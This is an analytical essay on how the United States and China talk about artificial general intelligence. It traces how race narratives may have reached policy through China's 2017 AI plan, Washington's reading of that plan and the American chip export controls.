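# How the United States and China talk about artificial general intelligence, and what that does to national AI strategy

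## What the two countries mean by AGI, and how a narrative can reach policy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Leaders in the United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead in AI, talk differently about AGI and about AI generally. In September 2026 President Donald Trump declared that whoever wins the AI race will gain a decisive global advantage, as Innocent reported in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (2026). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that officials at China's top economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, had earlier written an article for the state newspaper People's Daily comparing AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which are technologies that bring benefits as they spread.

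Both views exist in both countries. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", while the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, three leading Chinese developers, have said they want to build AGI. Official texts are mixed too, and some fit the stereotype of the other country better than their own. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021), a comparison of national AI strategies, quotes a 2018 White House document that describes AI as "a tool to empower the American worker" and China's 2017 national plan, which calls AI "a new focus of international competition".

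### What AGI means, and to whom

American definitions of AGI often include the idea of a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, gave what they consider the most common definition: systems that match or beat people on most cognitive tasks, and thereby give crucial strategic advantages to whoever builds them first. This combines a description of a machine with a forecast about world politics, and someone could accept one and reject the other. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Froman, writing as president of the Council on Foreign Relations, described a more demanding American goal, which many people would call superintelligence: AI that surpasses human cognitive power, does real knowledge work and improves itself.

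Chinese definitions vary at least as much. *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (Lu, 2026), from a Shanghai foreign-policy institute, defines AGI as a general-purpose system that can learn, reason and adapt across domains. This definition contrasts AGI with narrow AI built for a single task and does not refer to human ability, so there is no obvious level at which anyone could declare a race over. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, told a Chinese television interviewer that most company people who talk about AGI use the word to raise money. He then offered his own candidate for the first AGI agent, a simulated child named Tong Tong who started in one room and later had an apartment, a family and a virtual town. *What is AGI*, the Geopolitechs newsletter post that carries his remarks, adds that Chinese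 companies often have no shared definition even internally.

China's current five-year plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Three months later, Lu said that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. Lu's claim can be consistent with the plan, because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

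Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Since September 2026 it has also had a much looser meaning, because Trump told the United Nations that US documents would call AI "super intelligence", as Stan reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). Readers of later American statements have to work out which sense the speaker means. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that November, Trump said that Americans invented superintelligence, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). That only makes sense if he meant AI. In December he told reporters that whoever wins the race wins, full stop, but reports differ on what the race was for. AiF's *Трамп назвал микрочип самым мощным оружием в мире* gives it as superintelligence, and Life.ru's *Трамп заявил о превосходстве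 США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026) gives it as superiority in AI. The two reports may both be accurate, since the new American usage lets "superintelligence" mean AI in general.

Two more terms come up constantly, often together. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems improve the next AI systems, so that progress compounds. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. People cite self-improvement to argue that a small lead might become permanent, and loss of control to argue that the lead might be worthless to whoever holds it.

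### Can it act on its own, and does the first builder win?

People who take the tool view think advanced AI remains an instrument whose effects depend on who uses it and how widely. People who take the autonomous-power view think it may act on its own aims, escape control or overturn the order among states. The second label is too broad because it combines a question about the system, whether it can act on its own aims, with a question about rivalry between states, whether the first country to build it wins everything. People answer these two questions in every combination.

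Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. He treats AI as a tool, but one with very high stakes, because its ownership decides the outcome. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, also talks of winning, by which he means that the world runs on American chips and software. A country can win that contest partly and lose it later, so his is a race narrative without the winner-take-all claim. The planning commission's comparison with electricity is even further from both ideas.

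When Washington officials asked Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment who is ahead, they answered that "Artificial intelligence is winning", and that nobody is ready for what follows. People who take loss of control seriously have a reason to doubt the winner-take-all claim, since a state that cannot control its system gains little by building it first. But many people fear loss of control and still believe the winner takes all. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that both capitals understand the technology is unsafe but fear the other getting it first even more, so each has an incentive to launch an unfinished system. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes the same pairing from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which developers worry about AIs going rogue but press on because they expect to lose to China otherwise.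 These arguments about incentives are not based on any observed case, but they show why the combination worries people more than either belief alone.

The winner-take-all claim depends on a short lead producing a lasting advantage. Froman supposes that both countries reach AGI six months apart, and asks what happens in those six months to put the winner in a categorically different position. The usual answer is recursive self-improvement. The version of the claim popular in Washington after ChatGPT, as Transformer describes it, was that AGI is near, that it will arrive suddenly, and that whoever has it first gains lasting dominance. The last idea doesn't follow from the other two. It also requires that progress compound faster than a rival can copy it, and that the leader use the gap to shut the rival out.

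### Who does the talking

In the United States, company executives and investors are the people who talk most about an AGI race, and they talk directly to government. The day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the AI war. Think tanks and foundations supply much of the supporting analysis, and some of their staff move into government. Transformer describes this in detail, but its account is only partly independent. It draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it does not independently confirm the article in The Wire China. Transformer also discloses that its main funder has funded several of the institutions it describes.

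Executives also describe the future to the public. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared essays that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published in late 2024. The paper uses the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared, publicly performed vision of a good future that science and technology will make possible. Barkett argues that both men present AGI as a natural next step in history and their own firms as indispensable to it, and that they leave out alternatives such as a slower pace or different institutions in charge. Barkett read the two essays closely but did not study their readers, so it remains unclear how far the essays narrowed anyone's thinking.

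Chinese scientists and company founders debate AGI freely in public. Officials are more cautious, and their language usually passes down from the top of the Communist Party, though the order of steps can vary. After a meeting of the Politburo, the Party's roughly two dozen top leaders, state media publish a readout, a short summary in carefully chosen phrases. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues plans and opinions that turn such phrases into tasks for ministries and provinces. Articles in People's Daily and the Party's journals then explain the official line to officials and the public.

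The routine produces a lot of repetition. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke noticed Party journals recycling the official formula of an "effective market and conditionally active government". *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics* (Hine and Floridi, 2022) used software to compare local Chinese AI plans with a 2017 national action plan and found 418 matching passages. A match needed only four characters, so many of these are stock phrases. The stronger evidence is that Shenzhen and Nansha copied a section on healthcare research wholesale, and Guangzhou and Hubei did the same with one on industrial ecosystems. Hine and Floridi suspect that some local governments were just meeting a formal requirement. So a phrase that appears in twenty provincial plans does not amount to twenty pieces of evidence about what Chinese officials believe, because it may come from one decision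 that was copied. An outside reader can learn more from a phrase that appears for the first time or drops out of the next document.

### How talk could change policy

Bareis and Katzenbach give a useful account of how official talk about AI might have practical effects. They read strategy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, most of them from 2017 to 2019, and found much the same argument in all four countries: AI is inevitable, the nation must not fall behind, the outcome is uncertain, and so leaders must step in. They point out that the call for leaders to step in is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is inevitable. The promised futures differ a lot, with free markets and empowered workers in the American documents and social stability in the Chinese ones.

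They call these strategies a "hybrid of policy and discourse" because governments use the same documents to tell the story, allocate money and set rules. Once ministries have spent the money and firms have built on it, turning back gets expensive, and leaders who promised results feel pressure to deliver. The texts are performative in the sense that governments help bring about a future by forecasting it. This mechanism is plausible, but close reading can show only how a text argues, not whether a budget would have been smaller without it. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) treats an announcement as evidence of an institution's mandate, but requires an evaluation of its work as evidence of what it then did.

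A narrative might reach policy through at least four channels. One is agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials spend time on. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticizes this influence, complaining that governments convene taskforces and draft risk templates for hypothetical systems while the laws on workplace surveillance go out of date.

A narrative can also turn a subject into a security matter, a process political scientists call securitisation. Once an audience accepts that survival is at stake, it will tolerate secrecy, emergency spending and other measures it would normally resist. In 2024, a US congressional commission asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as reported in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The wartime comparison did much to present AGI as a security matter.

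When a narrative serves as justification, officials have already chosen the policy. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* presents AGI as the argument that ends all other arguments. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says China is used the same way in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day that DeepSeek released its R1 model, and David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that the revocation was right. The Biden administration used the race with China to defend tight limits on chip sales, and officials under Trump have used it to defend selling more, so the race narrative alone cannot explain either policy.

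Projection means assuming that a rival wants what you want. Geopolitechs argues that because Chinese officials say so little about AGI, Americans guess at what China is doing, and some even imagine a hidden Chinese Manhattan Project. Hine and Floridi found that the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentions China 205 times, while only one of the four national Chinese documents they examined names the United States, eight times and mostly in passing. But not naming a rival is weak evidence of indifference. China's 2017 plan refers to what "the world's major developed countries" were doing with AI, a phrase that presumably meant the United States above all.

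### Four checks

The same four checks apply to every case:

- **Timing.** Did the story reach the people in charge before they made the choice?
- **Wording.** Does the official text contain the story, or only commentary around it?
- **Testimony.** What reasons did the people who decided give, and did they give them at the time or afterwards?
- **Rival explanations.** Would chip supply, available capital or trade bargaining have produced the same policy anyway?

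Hine and Floridi recount an early American case that shows how a narrative can reach policy. In May 2018 the White House held a summit on AI for American industry. About three weeks later Defense Secretary Jim Mattis sent Trump a memo urging a national AI strategy and arguing, according to the New York Times, that the United States was not keeping pace with China's plans. In February 2019 Trump signed an executive order establishing the American AI Initiative.

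The timing fits the claim that the memo influenced the order. The wording partly fits, since the order reflects some themes of the Pentagon's own AI strategy. By the dates that Bareis and Katzenbach list, however, the Pentagon published its summary of that strategy on 12 February 2019, a day after the order, so publication dates alone would put the cause after the effect. There is little testimony, as the memo shows what Mattis wanted but not why Trump signed. There is also an obvious rival explanation, because officials at the May summit were talking about preserving American leadership before Mattis wrote the memo. Hine and Floridi conclude that direct causation is difficult to establish. The memo may well have helped to put a national strategy on the agenda, but whether it shaped the contents is much less clear.

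AI language can also conceal other motives. In *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) name status-seeking as a possible driver of the rivalry. That motive would push governments to compete whether or not they believed in AGI. After Beijing restricted rare-earth exports just before a planned Trump–Xi meeting, Froman wondered whether it wanted to damage the American AI effort or to have something to trade away.

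Rival explanations matter most for China's emphasis on diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. Beijing may favour diffusion because its officials see AI as a tool, but Chinese companies also have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones. Zhipu AI had raised around $2 billion in total when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs in that position. Froman left the question open with the phrase "by choice or by necessity". Both explanations predict the same policy while chips and capital stay scarce. If the shortage eases, officials who see AI as a tool should still favour factories and public services, while those who favoured diffusion only because of the shortage should start backing very large training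 runs.

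## AlphaGo and China's 2017 national AI plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that people in China have played for thousands of years. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the best player in the world. Before the match, Ke wrote that "the future belongs to AI", according to Quartz. Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) reported that Beijing blocked live coverage of his defeat. On 20 July 2017 the State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with the goal of world-leading AI by 2030.

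Many writers have since linked the matches to the plan by calling AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 shocked the United States into spending heavily on science and eventually putting people on the Moon. If the comparison holds, China's national AI strategy began as an attempt to catch up with a rival, and the Americans who later called it a race were describing one already under way.

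### Was AlphaGo a Sputnik moment?

The press accounts from the summer of 2017 trace back to the New York Times, which spoke to two unnamed professors who advised the Chinese government on AI. Quartz summarised them as saying that the Go defeats played a role in the plan's ambitions. In a 2017 article on the website of the Washington think tank CNAS, the same professors say that the games galvanized the country's politicians to invest. Kai-Fu Lee, a former Apple and Microsoft manager who runs a Chinese venture-capital fund, then popularised the Sputnik comparison in his book *AI Superpowers*. Of these people, only the two professors had worked with the government on the plan, and "played a role" is a fairly modest claim.

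Writers also disagree about which match was the turning point. Hine and Floridi date it to Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016, while the Star Tribune, reviewing Kai-Fu Lee's book, dates it to 27 May 2017, when Ke Jie lost. The later date is very hard to reconcile with the plan's timing. The State Council's notice is dated 8 July 2017, only six weeks after Ke's defeat, and ministries almost certainly needed longer than that to agree on a plan covering courts, orchards and military command. The New York Times had also reported around the time of the match that China was preparing a multibillion-dollar AI initiative, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?* Earlier that year, the government had added AI to its science and technology strategy for the period to 2030, according to MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's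 AI Future*.

The 2016 match fits better, since it left sixteen months for drafting. But Chinese AI policy was under way before then. The government's three-year AI plan of May 2016 says in its opening lines that it was written to carry out a 2015 State Council opinion (*"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank). *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily even earlier. So AlphaGo probably raised the priority of work that officials had already begun. That is still a real effect, since Hine and Floridi think Beijing treated AI as one technology among many until 2016 and began its efforts in earnest only afterwards.

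Another possible source of the shock was the United States' publication of its own AI plans. In October 2016 the Obama administration released a survey of AI policy and a research strategy, and in December a report on automation and the economy. The three reports hardly called for a national mobilization. They called for private companies to lead, with government paying for research that companies would neglect, and they emphasized widening the pool of people who work on AI. The economic report mentions China three times, and Hine and Floridi cite as an example a passage on Chinese students' mathematics scores.

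In these accounts, no participant has said publicly that the American reports shaped the Chinese plan. But the plan's wording suggests they may have, because the State Council cited the major developed countries' new AI plans to justify one for China. A later briefing, DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, also lists the United States first among countries with national AI strategies. The plan mentions neither AlphaGo nor Go. The documents alone therefore provide stronger evidence that Chinese planners were reacting to other governments' strategies than that they were reacting to AlphaGo. Both could easily be true, since officials rarely cite a televised defeat to justify a national programme.

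### The targets and the long list

The State Council set goals for three dates:

| Year | Goal for the technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Reach world-leading levels overall | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

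The 2030 target for the core industry was worth roughly $150 billion at the time. These industry sizes are the plan's only numerical targets for AI. The plan gives no total for government spending and no test for whether a machine has reached human-level intelligence.

The plan's most famous phrase, as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), is the goal for China to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The Chinese adjective, *zhuyao*, can mean either "primary" or "major", and Chinese has no article to show whether there could be more than one such centre. The translators chose "major" for the same word in "the world's major developed countries". An American who read that China hoped to become a major AI centre would have had less reason to worry. The plan is competitive under either translation, however, because the State Council also wanted China to build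 a "first-mover advantage" and to occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology.

Most of the plan concerns uses for AI. The State Council asked for smart factories, farms, fisheries and pharmaceutical regulation, and digital companions for old people. It wanted companies to choose the technical approaches and the market to supply much of the money, while government handled planning, safety and ethical rules. It presented AI as an answer to an ageing population and slowing growth.

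The sections on governance are more troubling. Officials wanted AI to help them "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", and described it as irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. They asked for systems to support judges, police and counter-terrorism officers. Defence has its own section as one of the plan's six main tasks. Civilian and military researchers would share results, and AI would support command decisions, war-gaming and equipment. The State Council also promised laws, ethical codes and safety assessments. It listed "robot alienation", an early and rather vague version of today's worries about loss of control, among the problems that countries should study together. But its stated priorities were jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

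The plan's translators disagreed about how to read it. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre compared it to a child's list for Santa. He argued that landing a person on the Moon was one clear goal, whereas the plan was a collection of wishes, some included only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. He still expected the government to spend considerable resources on it. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the influence of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing power and stood to gain a new office to run the plan. Elsa Kania took the competitive language more seriously and thought China might surpass the United States. These readings are compatible, because a ministry can invoke national competition to defend its budget even when the competition is real.

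### One phrase about general AI

The term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, appears once in the 2017 plan. It comes at the end of the first of eight entries in a box of research topics, where the State Council asks for work on data-driven mathematical models and theories of *tongyong* AI. In a study of Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022, CSET nevertheless states that China announced its intent to create AGI in the plan. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) describes the same phrase as a single passing mention.

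Chan's reading is closer to the text. The 2017 translators wrote "common AI" and evidently did not read the term as AGI. Elsewhere in the plan, *tongyong* describes chips, software, computing architectures and technical standards, where it plainly means "general-purpose" or "common". None of the goals for 2020, 2025 or 2030 depends on the research topic, and the plan assigns no agency to pursue it.

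Another passage in the plan gives CSET's side stronger support, though it doesn't use the term. The State Council's list of theoretical breakthroughs it wanted included hybrid intelligence whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level. In context this means people and machines working together, so it isn't AGI in the usual American sense, but it shows that the drafters had thought about machines contributing to human-level or better performance. CSET's survey found that most of the papers covered routine applications, but that a significant body of work dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI. This is decent evidence of what Chinese scientists were working on in the years after the plan, but much weaker evidence of what the State Council meant by one phrase in 2017. The same ambiguity came up again when the Politburo used the term in 2023.

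### What Xi Jinping asked for in 2018

In October 2018 Xi convened the Politburo for a study session on AI. At these sessions, experts brief the leadership and Xi then gives instructions. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, he called AI a key strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition. He asked for stronger basic theory and Chinese control of core technologies, and urged scientists to explore the field's "uncharted zones". He also tied AI to industrial upgrading and productivity.

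Jamestown argues that this blueprint "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". That is a large inference to draw from the absence of a term. Jamestown cites the call for "disruptive" breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems as a sign of frontier ambition, but the call repeats a line from the 2017 plan almost word for word, so it was established policy language by then. Jamestown is also inconsistent about the 2017 plan. It first quotes the *tongyong* phrase as proof that AGI was a core target, then later states that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term.

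Xi spoke openly at the study session of winning a global competition, which counts against a purely peaceful account of Chinese thinking. But he described AI as a lever and a resource, which fits the view of AI as a tool, in this case for competing with a rival. A month earlier, he had stressed better public services and city management in a letter to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, as quoted in the officials' briefing that DigiChina translated. The difference in emphasis isn't surprising, since the letter's audience included foreign companies and the study session was for the Party leadership.

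### How Washington read the plan

The competitive reading of the plan appeared within days, with Axios running the news under the headline "China declares AI war with U.S." Creemers warned that August against seeing the plan merely as a ploy for world domination, because Chinese officials were mainly concerned with problems at home, but this cautious reading spread less widely. Johnson (2018), in *China and the US are Racing to Develop AI Weapons*, linked AlphaGo and the plan to a growing arms race. The Council on Foreign Relations presented China's strategy as a credible threat to American technological leadership. Some people reversed the Sputnik comparison, and the plan became known as a new Sputnik moment for Washington, according to the South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*.

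The White House was slow to react. During Trump's first two years, members of his administration held that AI needed no moonshot and would flourish if government stayed out of the way. Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019, nineteen months after the Chinese plan and after Defense Secretary Mattis had written a memo about China's ambitions. The order promoted American technical standards, worker training and public trust in AI, and required an action plan for protecting economic and security interests. Several of these themes continued earlier American policy. The language changed more than the policy did. Hine and Floridi found that two Trump-era documents based on an Obama-era research plan used words such as "American" and "leadership" significantly more than the original. Neither document named China as a competitor, though it was the obvious one.

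The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, established in 2018, published its final report in March 2021. Its members warned that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States within a decade if trends continued. They called AI competition a competition of values that the country should embrace. They also recommended creating "choke points" to slow Chinese progress, an idea that later became prominent in American chip controls. In May 2021, senators from both parties introduced two bills to carry out the commission's recommendations.

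The competitive reading of China's ambitions reached official texts, first by implication in 2019 and then openly in 2021. The evidence of influence is better for the commission than for the executive order, because senators wrote bills specifically to implement the commission's advice. It is harder to judge how much of this goes back to the 2017 plan, because American officials were also responding to trade disputes, Chinese military modernisation and the progress of Chinese companies, some of which the Trump administration had already sanctioned. The commission warned about leadership in AI generally, so its warning did not depend on believing that AGI was close or that the first country to build it would win everything.

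### An early warning about race talk, and the reply

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objected to the race framing early on, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of a race itself. Even if no race exists yet, the talk can make other countries feel threatened and make cooperation harder. It can also help start a race, since a government that hears a rival declare one has a reason to join. A real race gives developers reasons to cut corners on safety and governance, and it can raise the risk of conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to offer other ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration.

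The South China Morning Post column contains a good example of the reasoning that worried them. It presents Beijing as having to compete for superintelligence even at the risk of unleashing a power it cannot control. The 2017 plan does not commit China to taking that risk.

Defenders of the race reading reply that the competition doesn't depend on American rhetoric. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly agree, since they cite China's goals as evidence that governments were really changing their strategies. The defenders can also point to the plan's first-mover language, its military section and Xi's talk of winning. If a rival is already competing, a country that softens its rhetoric may fall behind. Jamestown adds that applying AI widely and pushing for breakthroughs are parts of the same Chinese strategy, so the material on hospitals and factories doesn't show that Beijing is indifferent to frontier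 AI.

This reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks China wasn't competing in AI, but it is less convincing as evidence of a race to AGI. Hine and Floridi found that both national and local Chinese plans put applications ahead of basic research, which is an odd priority for a government that expected one breakthrough to decide everything. The defenders also don't address Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's main concern, that race talk could make a real competition more dangerous even if every claim about China's ambitions were correct.

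## American chip export controls and the belief that AI decides the balance of power

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making them. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended controls of this kind nineteen months earlier. The controls are probably the best test of whether a narrative changed American policy, because they cost American companies sales and because two of the officials behind them have explained their thinking at length.

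### What the rules restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, summarised the new rules in a press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters needed a licence to send China chips above a set level of performance, or computers containing them, and officials would normally refuse. Exporters also needed a licence for goods going into a Chinese supercomputer. The controls covered many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, relies on factories in Taiwan.

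The bureau also tried to limit China's ability to make such chips itself. Suppliers needed a licence to equip any factory in China that made processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (a smaller number means a more advanced process), working-memory chips at 18 nanometres or less, or storage chips with 128 or more layers. Officials would normally refuse if a Chinese company owned the factory, and decide case by case if a multinational did. Americans also needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories develop or produce chips.

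### The reasons officials gave at the time

The Bureau of Industry and Security began the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), by writing mainly about weapons and surveillance. It said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous weapons, design nuclear and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its citizens. It quoted an American intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

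They also cited China's 2017 plan, with its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, as part of the case for American controls. The old translation problem recurred when officials wrote in the rule that China intended to become "the world leader" in AI, while a Commerce official said "a world leader" in the press release.

This explanation does not mention AGI, and someone who expected AI progress to stop in 2022 could have agreed with nearly all of it. The worry about supercomputers was also older than the current AI boom. The bureau tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations that were already on a trade blacklist. Four of them had been listed since 2015, because American officials believed their supercomputers were helping nuclear-weapons work. But the bureau was clearly concerned about AI too. Its press release noted that it had recently restricted particular chips "essential for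 highly capable artificial intelligence applications".

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had gone further three weeks earlier. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", staying only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The bureau tied the new rules to this phrase at a public briefing on 13 October, according to *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter.

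The phrase implies a broader policy than the rule's stated reasons do. A government worried only about nuclear weapons would try to keep chips from weapons laboratories, while one that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to slow the whole industry. Sullivan didn't mention AGI, however. He listed AI alongside microelectronics and quantum computing, and gave biotechnology and clean energy the same importance as computing. His speech is good evidence that the White House thought technological leadership would decide the balance of power, but weaker evidence that it thought AI alone would.

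When officials updated the rules in October 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, AI had become more central to the case for the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that China wanted to use AI models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Export Compliance Daily reported that the bureau said it had designed the new rules specifically to slow China's development of advanced AI for military use. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also said that "we don't want to be more restrictive than necessary", which is hard to reconcile with keeping the largest possible lead.

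### What officials said later

Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, described the origins of the policy in a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He and a handful of colleagues arrived in 2021 already convinced that computing power was central to AI. Their strongest evidence was a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. In the summer of 2020, Buchanan had argued in Foreign Affairs that Americans should focus on computing power instead of data. The group spent 2021 and 2022 getting the controls adopted.

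This is much better evidence of influence than the Mattis memo provides for Trump's 2019 executive order. The people who held the belief had published it before they entered government, then pushed the policy through themselves. Buchanan said that Sullivan and other senior staff listened to them when few people cared about AI.

But Buchanan said the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". Officials had justified them by citing nuclear weapons, cryptology and other uses of the chips, and he called that justification completely true. Even if he is right that the policy made sense without AGI, it may still have been adopted when it was because the people behind it expected very powerful AI. He was also speaking three years later, when his bet on computing power looked good, so he had some reason to stress his group's foresight.

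Sullivan talked about AGI more directly in a mid-2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said the original aim was to avoid giving a serious competitor an input it could use against the United States. He had used the phrase "small yard, high fence" for strict controls on a short list of technologies, and he said generative AI then "made us think differently about what exactly is inside the yard". By 2025 he said openly that he wanted the United States to win the race to AGI or superintelligence, and that denying China computing power would help.

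Even so, Sullivan did not expect an end state in which one side just wins. He treated AGI within a few years as a possibility that governments should plan for, and said he found recursive self-improvement hard to grasp.

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, objected that the case for the controls kept changing. He said supporters had first wanted to deny China military applications, then frontier models, and now hoped only that America could run ten times as many AI workers as China. He asked whether the United States was becoming the bad guy by denying ordinary Chinese people an AI doctor. Sullivan said this was not the aim. He argued that the same chips serve civilian and military purposes, and that Chinese technology companies have such deep ties to the military that nobody could enforce a civilian-only sale.

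Labenz has a point, because when the reasons for a policy keep changing while the restrictions remain, officials probably came up with some of those reasons afterwards. But the technology changed as well. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rules, and officials presumably learned from it.

### Was it a race to the bomb?

Chan claims that key Biden officials followed a "race to the bomb" logic, in which China would overturn the balance of power if it reached AGI first, and that this later became a key rationale for the export controls. He doesn't name the officials or cite a document. His claim poorly describes the reasons officials published in 2022 and 2023, but it fits what Sullivan said in 2025 reasonably well, so the word "later" makes it easier to defend. Froman also links the chip restrictions to the race toward AGI, though like Chan, he is an outside commentator.

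The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that a small group of officials believed AI would matter enormously to national power and that computing power was the way to lead in it, and that this belief probably changed policy. Without it, the older worries about weapons laboratories might well have led only to more blacklisting of particular buyers, as in 2015, 2019 and 2021. A rival explanation is that Washington was already becoming tougher on Chinese chips before Buchanan's group arrived. The first Trump administration had stopped Huawei, China's leading chip designer, from using the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

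The gaps in the controls also count against the bomb comparison, because officials who really saw AI as a race like the one for the bomb would presumably have closed them sooner. The administration negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking equipment instead of trying to block foreign sales outright, and it took about two more years to restrict the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Buchanan's interviewer said exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls began. Buchanan said his own view was "always maximalist", but that others had to balance more concerns.

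### Winning by selling chips

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Its AI diffusion rule let close allies buy advanced chips fairly freely, capped sales to most other countries and kept China shut out. Sullivan's later comments about the Gulf states suggest why the administration set the caps. He was willing to sell chips to countries that could keep them secure, but he wanted the most advanced training runs to stay in the United States.

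In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Commerce officials complained that the rule would burden American companies and treat dozens of countries as second-class partners.

Nvidia and David Sacks had a different idea of how to win. They argued that customers who cannot buy American chips will buy Huawei's, write software for them and pay for Huawei's next generation. Moving software from one company's chips to another's is expensive, so customers tend to keep buying the chips they started with. Chan (2026) gave Congress some evidence for this in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*. The controls have pushed Chinese AI developers to work closely with Huawei and other domestic chipmakers on a system that excludes American technology, and Huawei's latest chips are more compatible with Nvidia's software, which makes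 switching to Huawei easier.

This argument explains the end of the diffusion rule fairly well, since that decision mostly concerned countries other than China. Trump was also in the Gulf that week announcing large data-centre deals, so a wish to close them may have mattered as much.

Sales to China itself are harder to explain this way. The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to fit within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling it to China without a licence. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue. Sacks worked in the White House the whole time, so his argument alone can't explain why officials blocked the chip in April and allowed it in July.

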